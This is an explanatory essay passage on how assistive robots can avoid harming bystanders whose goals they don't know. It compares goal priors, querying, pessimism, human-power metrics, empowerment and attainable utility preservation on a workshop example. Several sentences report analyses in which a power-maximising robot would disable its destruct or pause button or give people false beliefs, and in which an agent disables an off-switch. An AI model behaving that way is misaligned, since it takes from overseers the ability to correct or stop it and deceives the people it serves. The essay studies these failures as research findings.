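A share added afterwards has the opposite fault, because no evidence can reduce it. The robot would keep the door clear even if it knew the workshop's only user ran up the steps every day. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a similar choice for a designer who believes people never reward a certain action in a certain situation. An absolute prior makes the action impossible for the agent, whatever it experiences. A mixture prior gives some probability to "never" and the rest to an ordinary distribution, so the first contrary observation rules out "never" and the agent learns normally from then on. In the workshop, a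 sensible compromise would let evidence about access, but not evidence about birdhouses, reduce the access share.

### Keeping goals from competing

Evidence about birdhouses affects the probability of the door goal only because both goals belong to one distribution, whose probabilities must sum to one. Alamdari and colleagues allow a separate distribution for each person or subgroup, which prevents evidence about one person's goals from affecting the probabilities of another's when the two have separate distributions.

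Suppose the workshop robot considers the next visitor separately from the regular user, and the membership list implies a 0.06 probability that this visitor needs the step-free door. The birdhouse stays at 0.32, the penalty for blocking the door is 0.6, and the robot protects both the birdhouse and access to the door without a reserved share.

Counting people separately also adds up their losses. If ten people use the workshop and each has only a 0.01 probability of needing the door, the expected penalty is 10 × 10 × 0.01 = 1, twice what the robot loses by keeping the door clear. Adding losses also makes the robot more careful with anything else that each of the ten might want, including old paint tins.

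Within each person's distribution, evidence for one goal still lowers the probability of the others. The designer can avoid this by treating each need as a separate yes-or-no question, since somebody can both want to finish a birdhouse and use a wheelchair. The probability of needing the door then stays at 0.01 as evidence for the birdhouse goal accumulates, but separate questions don't raise a rare need's probability above its threshold.

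Minimum weights can protect people whose goals the prior did not expect. A designer might decide that shutting somebody out of the building always counts as an expected loss of at least 0.06, whatever the prior implies. The penalty for blocking the door is then at least 0.6, and no weight is taken from the birdhouse. Entering a larger loss is less reliable. A loss of 10 lowers the door's probability threshold to 0.005. The door is still protected after six evenings, when its probability is 0.0068, but not after twelve, when its probability has fallen to 0.0004.

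Somebody has to decide which harms are serious enough. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) discusses weighting people by how much they have at stake, so that a large group with little to lose doesn't automatically override a small group that bears the consequences. It warns that stakes may be uncertain or impossible to compare, and that people may misreport them to gain influence. It concludes that such weights don't replace fixed constraints. A rule that the robot must never block an accessible entrance would work without an estimate of how likely someone is to need it, but the designer has to think to include the rule.

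### Noticing that a goal is missing

Reserved shares and minimum weights protect only goals that somebody has listed, and even a worst-case penalty covers only the worst case among those goals. To protect people with other goals, the robot must first notice that its list is incomplete. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) observed in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that even methods that track uncertainty estimate which hypothesis is right without checking whether any of them is.

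Bobu and colleagues extended this work in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) by inferring a person's rationality coefficient κ along with their goal. κ is high for a goal that makes the person's actions look sensible. If the actions look almost random under every listed goal, κ is low for all of them, and the robot can treat the person's goal as unknown.

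The researchers tested this with 12 people, who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot considered three things that might matter to them: closeness to the table, distance from a laptop, and smooth, efficient movement. When people were asked to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot was highly confident in the right goal in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. The researchers then asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a goal the robot had no way to represent. The robot had low confidence in every goal it considered, as intended.

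The method failed when the researchers changed where people stood at the start. Some paths that avoided the person now also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that those people cared about the laptop. A listed goal can hide a missing one whenever the two predict similar behaviour, as the timber goal hid the wheelchair user's. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often as the list of hypotheses becomes more expressive, and think only much more human input would reveal the gap.

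Suppose somebody in the workshop pushes the robot's crates away from the step-free door every evening. A person with any of the listed goals would do this with probability 0.05, and a person choosing at random among four actions would do it with probability 0.25. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.01 that none of the listed goals explains this person's behavior, that probability rises to 0.56 after three such evenings.

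Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with someone could stop and ask about corrections it can't explain, while one assisting nearby could ignore them. Ignoring a bystander's correction would be a mistake, because moving the crates may be the bystander's only chance to object.

Fu and colleagues' robot stops helping when the person's movements fit none of the goals it has proposed, and it uses that mismatch to guide which goals it proposes next. Eleven of the 12 people who tried the system preferred it to the alternatives, which included steering the arm unaided. The robot can safely stop helping because the person can still steer the arm with the joystick. A robot that works alone at night has nobody to hand control to, so the nearest equivalent is to leave the crates where the person pushed them.

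The robot also needs a model that it can add the new goal to. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) argues that existing models of assistance can't represent open-ended preferences that change over time, and it proposes a class of models with no predefined list of objects.

All of these methods need behaviour to observe, and a wheelchair user who has never got into the building has left none. A check that starts from the robot's plan doesn't need any. *DiscernBench* (2026), a test of how language-model agents handle requests in institutions, includes a prompt for judging whether complying with a reasonable-sounding request would cause harm to others that isn't obvious from the request. A language model given the plan "stack the crates in front of the step-free door" will probably mention wheelchair users, even if it would have left them out when listing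 visitors' goals. The prompt produces only a label and a one-sentence reason, so the designer still has to decide how much weight to give the warning.

### Asking the people affected

Asking people what they want is often easier than inferring it, but a robot that uses its prior to decide when to ask will rarely ask about unexpected goals. After the six evenings, the chance that the workshop user needs the step-free door is 0.0068. If they do, a truthful answer lets the robot avoid a penalty of 10 by giving up 0.5, a net gain of 9.5. The expected value of asking is therefore 0.0068 × 9.5, or about 0.065, and the robot asks only if doing so reduces its reward by less than that. The robot assigns no value to asking about a goal that isn't on its list.

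*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) avoids this problem by having the agent ask about features of the environment instead of goals. The agent leaves each feature unchanged unless it knows that changing it is fine. It ignores features that no good plan would change, then asks one question about a limited number of the rest. For each possible question, it calculates how much worse its plan could turn out than if it had asked about other features. It picks the question for which this worst-case loss, called maximum regret, is smallest.

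Suppose the workshop robot may ask about one feature. If it asks about the door, it could lose 2 by not learning that it can throw out the birdhouse, whereas if it asks about the birdhouse, it could lose at most 0.5. It therefore asks about the birdhouse and keeps the door clear, even though it has no information about wheelchair users. This criterion, minimax regret, picks the question with the smallest worst-case loss and requires no probabilities. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) contrasts minimax regret with Bayesian methods because minimax regret limits the loss under every reward function the system considers possible.

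When no useful plan is known to be safe, the agent has to ask more questions. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh study how an agent can find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, while asking about as few side effects as possible.

In both papers, the agent directs its questions to the user who assigned the task. An operator who always uses the steps may answer that nobody minds about the door. To protect bystanders, the robot has to ask them directly, and it can't reach some of them.

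The robot also has to interpret silence correctly. Suppose it estimates from the membership list a 0.06 probability that a wheelchair user needs the door, and it puts up a notice inviting objections to the crates. If a wheelchair user does need the door, the probability that they see the notice and reply is 0.3. If nobody replies, the estimate falls to about 0.043, just below the threshold, and the robot blocks the door. If the robot mistakenly assumes that everyone affected would reply, its estimate falls to zero. Silence after a notice inside the workshop, which wheelchair users can't see from the street, should hardly change the estimate.

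*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about using an AI to stand in for an absent person. In a study about home energy use, people helped to develop agents that would represent their preferences. Some then endorsed the agents' views as their own, even though they and the agents expressed those views in clearly different ways. If people don't reliably notice when a stand-in misrepresents them, a designer is unlikely to notice on behalf of someone who is absent. According to the study, many agents may also misrepresent people in the same way, because they share training data and developers' decisions.

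### Pausing before harm that is hard to undo

A robot with no answer can sometimes postpone the decision. Suppose the birdhouse has survived only four evenings, so its probability is 0.12 and the robot would normally throw it out. Putting it on a shelf for a month costs 0.3, and an owner who wants it will collect it in that time with probability 0.9. The robot should store it if

10 × P(g) × 0.9 > 0.3

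This holds for any probability above about 0.033, a much lower threshold than the 0.20 for sparing the birdhouse permanently. But under the uniform prior the probability is 0.01, so the robot would still throw the birdhouse out. To cover goals that have very low probability under the prior or are missing from it, the pause has to be a rule, such as storing anything handmade for a month. Storage helps less with the door, because a visitor who turned back has already lost the evening even if the robot moves its crates later.

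Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, study an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment, where some mistakes are permanent. In unfamiliar situations, the agent asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. They prove that, under certain assumptions, both the number of questions and the agent's regret (the total reward it loses compared with the mentor) grow more slowly than the time it operates. One assumption is that lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones.

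The guarantee weakens as situations take more dimensions to describe. With n dimensions, the bound on regret grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). That power is 0.75 for one dimension and about 0.95 for ten, so with ten dimensions the bound grows nearly as fast as T.

The mentor's behaviour is also the standard for regret, so an agent that stacks crates in front of the door has no regret if the mentor would do the same. And an evening can look entirely familiar to the robot even if a wheelchair user is about to visit for the first time.

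Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove a guarantee closer to what bystanders need. Their agent considers its most probable models of the world, taking enough of them that their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. It then plans for the worst of these models or hands the decision to a mentor. If the threshold is high enough, the agent will very probably never be the first to cause an event, even if the designer has not specified that event. If nobody has ever blocked the step-free door, such a robot would leave it clear without knowing why anyone needs it.

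The protection lasts only until the mentor blocks the door once. Cohen and Hutter also assume that the true world is among the agent's models, and they acknowledge that their agent needs too much computation to be practical. The chosen share also matters a great deal. If the workshop robot applied the same rule to its goal prior with a share of 95%, after twelve evenings it would consider only the birdhouse, because the birdhouse has a probability of 0.96.

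### Testing a prior with withheld goals

The figures for the reserved share come from an invented workshop, with categories that suit the step-free door. To find out whether a prior protects people it did not expect, a designer can hide some known goals from it:

1. Ask real bystanders what they need, how badly they would be affected without it, and how common the need is.
2. Remove some of these goals from everything used to build the prior, including the list of candidates, the recordings and any examples in a language model's prompt.
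3. Build the prior, put it into the penalty and let the system plan.
4. For each withheld goal, measure how much value a person with that goal loses compared with the baseline.
5. Repeat the test with a uniform prior, with the true frequencies of all the goals, and with no penalty.

The fourth step has to use the losses of people who have the withheld goals, not the system's own estimate of expected harm. When the workshop robot blocks the door, the expected harm under its own prior is only 0.0068, but the person who needs the door loses 1. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) argues that an evaluator should also evaluate any prior built into an agent. The evaluator should therefore judge the agent by the beliefs of its designer or of a third party.

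Withholding a whole category of goals is a harder test than withholding goals at random. *MAGELLAN* (2025), which studies agents that choose their own learning goals, takes separate training and test sets from a space of 19,531,250 goals. Both sets combine the same kinds of ingredients, such as plants, animals and water. A random split like this would be too easy for a side-effect penalty, because a robot that protects the birdhouse for somebody who may want to finish it will also protect it for somebody who wants to paint it. If the designer instead removes the access category from the five in the workshop, the reserved share goes entirely to the other four, and the robot blocks the door again.

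Nobody can remove wheelchair users from the text a language model has already learned from. When the prior comes from a language model, the test should therefore include needs specific to the place, such as a user's need to have one flickering lamp off in order to work.

An average over the withheld goals can hide large losses to the people the test is meant to find. If the loss is 10 for one goal in 50 and zero for the others, the average is only 0.2, so the designer should also report the largest losses. The results should include the task reward the robot gave up, because a robot that never enters the workshop would pass every other part of the test.

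## Preserving people's options without estimating their goals

All the methods so far estimate what people want and then try to limit the damage when the estimate is wrong. The main rival position is that a system should protect people's ability to reach many different goals without forming any belief about which ones they hold. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, defend this position on the grounds that preferences change, behaviour doesn't determine them, and any prediction of them is uncertain. Their robot has no task of its own and acts to increase a measure of human power.

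### Counting the goals a person can reach

The measure starts from a list of possible goals. Each goal is an event somebody might want to bring about, such as the birdhouse being finished. For each goal g, the robot works out C(g), the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried. The person's power is then

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over the list and ζ (zeta) is a number above 1.

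The formula uses probabilities instead of rewards because probabilities lie between 0 and 1 for everybody, so nobody's goals can outweigh other people's by having enormous rewards. But this also means every goal counts the same. The formula can treat being shut out of the workshop as ten times as bad as losing a birdhouse only by counting the other goals that are lost along with the workshop.

Setting the exponent ζ above 1 gives relatively more weight to goals a person can reach reliably. At ζ = 1, four goals that each have a 0.5 probability of being reached count as much as two certain ones. At ζ = 2, they count as much as only one certain goal, since 4 × 0.5² = 1. Heitzig and Potham prefer ζ = 2 for its symmetry, since a person who can choose freely among k outcomes has a power of log₂ k, while a person for whom chance picks one of the k has a power of −log₂ k.

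The logarithm makes power add up across separate parts of life. A person who can do any of ten things in the workshop and any of eight at home has 80 combinations to choose from, so their total power is log₂ 80 = log₂ 10 + log₂ 8. Power is measured in bits, and one bit is the power to settle one yes-or-no question.

Suppose the workshop user can reach each of 100 goals with certainty. Losing any one of them lowers the measure by log₂(100/99), or 0.0145 bits. For somebody who can reach only ten goals, losing one lowers it by log₂(10/9), or 0.152 bits. The measure therefore gives more weight to losses for people with few options, but it gives the birdhouse the same weight as a goal nobody has, such as keeping an old paint tin balanced on the lathe.

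If the robot's penalty is 10 for each bit the user loses, throwing out the birdhouse and moving the tin each carry a penalty of 0.145. Under the uniform prior, each penalty was 0.1. For small losses from a long list, the two methods differ only by a constant factor of about 1.44, so a robot that forms no belief about goals will treat the birdhouse much as a robot that thinks all goals are equally likely would.

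The exponent also lets a gain on an easy goal outweigh an equal loss on a difficult one. Suppose a user can finish the birdhouse with probability 0.9 and a cabinet with probability 0.3. With ζ = 2, these contribute 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90 to the sum. If the robot makes the birdhouse certain and cuts the chance of finishing the cabinet to 0.2, they contribute 1.04. This counts as a gain even if the user only ever wanted the cabinet.

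### Adding up power across people

Heitzig and Potham do not simply add people's power together, because a robot could then raise the total by giving more to those who already have most. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), the total for everyone is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I)

where the sum runs over people and ξ (xi) sets the aversion to inequality. The 2025 paper uses a similar formula and chooses ξ = 1. Each person then adds 1 divided by their effective number of goals to the sum, and the robot tries to keep the sum small. Taking one goal from somebody with ten raises the sum by 0.0111. Taking one from somebody with 100 raises it by 0.0001, about 110 times less.

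Setting ξ = 1 partly protects a person's last choice. If two people each have two options, no gain to one of them can make up for reducing the other to a single option. The protection can fail when there are more beneficiaries. With three people who have two options each, the sum is 1.5. If the robot reduces one of them to a single option and gives each of the others five, the sum falls to 1.4, and the robot counts this as an improvement. According to a result in the 2026 paper, ruling out such a trade against nine beneficiaries requires ξ to be at least log₂ 10, or about 3.3.

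In a well-equipped workshop the protection is much stronger. If ten users can each reach 100 goals, the sum is 0.1. If the robot shuts one of them out, leaving only the goal of staying outside, that person contributes 1 to the sum, and nothing the robot does for the other nine can offset it.

This helps a wheelchair user only if the robot's model of human behaviour includes the fact that they can't climb the steps. The earlier examples treated entry by the step-free door as a goal, but Heitzig and Potham's framework treats needing that door as a fact about what the person can do. If the robot models every visitor as able to climb steps, it will calculate that blocking the door barely reduces anyone's options.

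Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.01 to the next visitor being a wheelchair user. Heitzig and Potham's rule for chance events can average the contributions to the sum before taking the logarithm, which gives bad outcomes extra weight. Blocking the door then lowers expected power from 6.64 to 5.65 bits. At 10 per bit, the penalty is 9.9, far more than the 0.5 the robot loses by keeping the door clear. The robot would keep the door clear at any probability above about 0.0004, compared with a threshold of 0.05 in the original example.

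Most of this large improvement comes from counting everything a person loses when they can't get in. But the robot still has to estimate who might come, and its recordings may leave out wheelchair users.

### What follows from the axioms

The 2026 paper derives the formula from axioms, which are conditions that any measure of power should arguably meet. The proof for one person's power goes in four steps:

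1. Power depends only on how attainable the goals are, and not on which goals they are. It rises with each probability, an unchanged goal doesn't affect how two situations compare, and adding an unreachable goal makes no difference. These conditions force a sum over goals.
2. Moving probability from a harder goal to an easier one increases power. This forces the terms of the sum to grow faster and faster as the probability rises.
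3. Delaying all goals equally doesn't change which of two situations gives more power. This forces each term to be a power of C(g), and step 2 makes the exponent larger than 1.
4. Power adds up across independent parts of life. This forces the logarithm.

Anybody who rejects the formula must therefore reject an axiom. For bystanders, the axiom to question is the first condition in step 1, which assumes that it doesn't matter which goals a person can reach. A designer who thinks getting into a building matters more than balancing a paint tin has no reason to accept that condition.

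Heitzig and Potham then work out what a robot with this objective would do in simple situations. The robot would limit the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. For a Boltzmann-rational person with rationality coefficient κ, the best number is about (e^κ − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is 19 for κ = 3 and ζ = 2. Such a limit is sensible for a menu, but the measure doesn't favor one set of 19 over another, so the robot is as likely to drop an unusual option as a popular one.

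The robot would also ask for confirmation before carrying out an order. Suppose a person errs 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces a goal's value by 1%. Without confirmation, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89. Asking once raises it to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly, so the robot asks once.

Other results are less reassuring. The robot would usually let people pause it, but it would disable a button that destroys it, because people would then lose its help permanently. If it considered its help valuable enough, it might disable the pause button too. Heitzig and Potham also expect that it might give people false beliefs about one another if doing so helped people reach more goals.

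The two papers contain only one simulation, a small gridworld in the 2025 paper where a locked door separates a person from part of the grid. The robot's list of the person's possible goals contained every open cell, and the robot didn't know which one the person wanted. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. The test had one person and no conflict of interest, so it provides no evidence about how the measure treats bystanders.

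### Who chooses the list of goals

A measure that doesn't estimate what people want still needs someone to write a list of goals. The 2025 paper suggests deriving the list from representations of human goals in language or foundation models. This would avoid collecting data about particular people, but the list would have the same gaps described earlier.

According to an appendix to the 2026 paper, the choice of list can distort the measure or let someone manipulate it, for instance by splitting some goals into more variants than others. Listing the birdhouse as three separate goals would raise the penalty for throwing it out from 0.0145 to 0.043 bits, just as it would triple the birdhouse's weight under a uniform prior.

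The appendix proposes making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to choose the goals. The result depends on how finely the robot's model describes the world. Suppose the model records only whether each object in the workshop is there, and the user can control this independently for each one. Permanently throwing out any one object halves the number of states the user can reach, a loss of exactly one bit. The birdhouse then counts the same as an offcut, as it does with a uniform prior over states.

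Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show how close the measure is to a uniform prior. For a list of N goals, the formula is the same as

I = log₂ N + log₂ (average of C(g)^ζ)

If C(g)^ζ is the probability that a person with goal g succeeds, its average over goals is the probability that a person succeeds when their goal is drawn from the robot's uniform prior. N is fixed, so ranking situations by power is the same as ranking them by this probability.

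Even so, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues maintain that the robot's score carries no prior, because the robot knows the list of goals but has no belief about which one is real. This fairly describes how the robot computes the score, but it makes no difference to a bystander, since a robot that had a uniform prior and maximised the same probability would make the same choices. The measure is neutral only in that it treats all listed goals alike.

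### Protecting control without a list

Empowerment is an older measure that does not require estimating a person's goals. It is the largest amount of information that the person's actions can carry about what happens next. In a deterministic world, it equals the logarithm of the number of different futures the person can bring about.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) tested an assistant that increased a person's empowerment. A simulated person in a gridworld tried to reach a goal but had heavy blocks around them that only the assistant could move. The paper compared this assistant with one that inferred the person's goal from their movements, using 100 trials with random goals. The table gives the success rates, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

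| Assistant | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal from every space on the grid | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Increases empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference was faster and just as reliable when the list was short and contained the right goal. It often failed when the list was wrong, and did no better when the list was complete. It failed when the assistant put a block on the person's goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so it never corrected the mistake. Similarly, if a wheelchair user turns back at a blocked door, a robot gets no further evidence of where they wanted to go.

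Du and colleagues also had real people steer a simulated spacecraft to a landing site. An assistant trained with a rough substitute for empowerment significantly increased their success rate. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) recommended the paper but noted that its experiments used simplistic domains.

Empowerment can also reward the wrong kind of control. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a robot that can give a person either a board of seven switches that affect nothing else, or the ability to reach any of four goals. Over three steps, the switches give the person 9 bits of empowerment and the goals about 3.7. A robot that maximises empowerment chooses the switches, and the person can't reach any goal. A robot that uses Heitzig and Potham's measure chooses the goals, because the measure's list of goals includes all four but not the positions of the switches. The list is therefore a source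 of bias, but it is also the robot's only information about which options are worth having.

It also matters whose control the robot protects. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one user in gridworlds that also contained a bystander. Compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, these assistants reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. (Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite the range as 27% to 56%.) The assistant didn't need to know the user's goals to cause this harm. For example, it could push a box out of the user's way and into the bystander's path.

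### Randomly chosen goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, protect options with goals that are not meant to resemble anybody's. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of random reward functions. It then lowers the agent's reward for any action a that changes how well it could pursue them, compared with doing nothing (∅):

penalty = λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / scale

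Here λ is the weight of the penalty, Qᵢ is the Q-value for random reward i, and the scale keeps the penalty from depending on the size of the rewards. The penalty counts increases in Q-values as well as decreases. Otherwise an agent that was about to be shut down could escape without penalty, since escaping improves its ability to pursue every reward.

In small gridworlds, five random rewards were enough to prevent side effects such as pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner. Turner and colleagues attribute this to goals depending on one another, so an agent that stays able to pursue a few of them usually stays able to pursue the right one, even if it isn't in the set. The method failed a test in which the agent disabled an off-switch, because the penalty compared only one step and missed most of the delayed effect. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) found that a single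 random reward was enough to avoid many side effects in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life.

Suppose a penalty uses five goals, each to reach one state drawn at random. If an action makes half of all states unreachable, it will block at least one of these goals with probability 0.97. If it makes one state in a hundred unreachable, the probability is only 0.05. A few random goals can therefore protect things required for many goals, such as an intact floor, but will rarely protect something that only one person needs.

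The penalty also measures the agent's own abilities. A robot that can climb the steps, or move its crates at will, loses almost nothing by stacking them in front of the step-free door. The same mistake left the allergic cook unable to cook in the kitchen test. Designers also have to choose λ by trial and error. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) criticises the method for this and for not guaranteeing how often harm occurs. It proposes adjusting λ while the agent runs to keep the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes within a limit.

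### When each approach has the advantage

Estimating goals works better when the robot can't avoid removing something and has good evidence about what people use. After the birdhouse has survived six evenings, the penalty is 3.2 for throwing it out and 0.07 for spoiling any other single goal, so the robot can clear the scrap and keep the birdhouse. Under the power measure, weighted at 10 per bit, the penalty is 0.145 in either case, and the robot clears both the scrap and the birdhouse.

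Preserving options works better when one action closes off many goals, especially if the robot knows little about the people affected. When six of the hundred goals need the step-free door, blocking it lowers the power measure by 0.089 bits, for a penalty of 0.89, so the robot keeps it clear. Evidence about birdhouses doesn't change this figure, whereas with estimated goals the six evenings were enough to make the robot block the door. The power measure also covers goals that people will take up later, provided they are on the list, because it doesn't depend on people's current goals.

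The power measure doesn't protect a single rare goal cheaply either, since it gives every goal the same small weight.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle way, in which the robot starts out ignorant of people's goals and replaces the plain sum over goals with an average under a prior that it updates. In the workshop, this would raise the penalty for losing the birdhouse to 0.56 bits, enough to save it. But the penalty for losing any other single goal would fall from 0.0145 to about 0.010 bits, because raising one goal's probability would again lower the others'. The designer would therefore again need something like a reserved share.

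Another of their proposals separates the two calculations. The robot infers what its operator wants and helps with it, but only through actions that are not expected to reduce people's total power in the long run. Gains can offset small losses under this rule, so the robot could throw out offcuts if the cleared floor let people do more. But if the ten users could each reach 100 goals, it could not permanently shut one of them out, however much the other nine would gain from the space.
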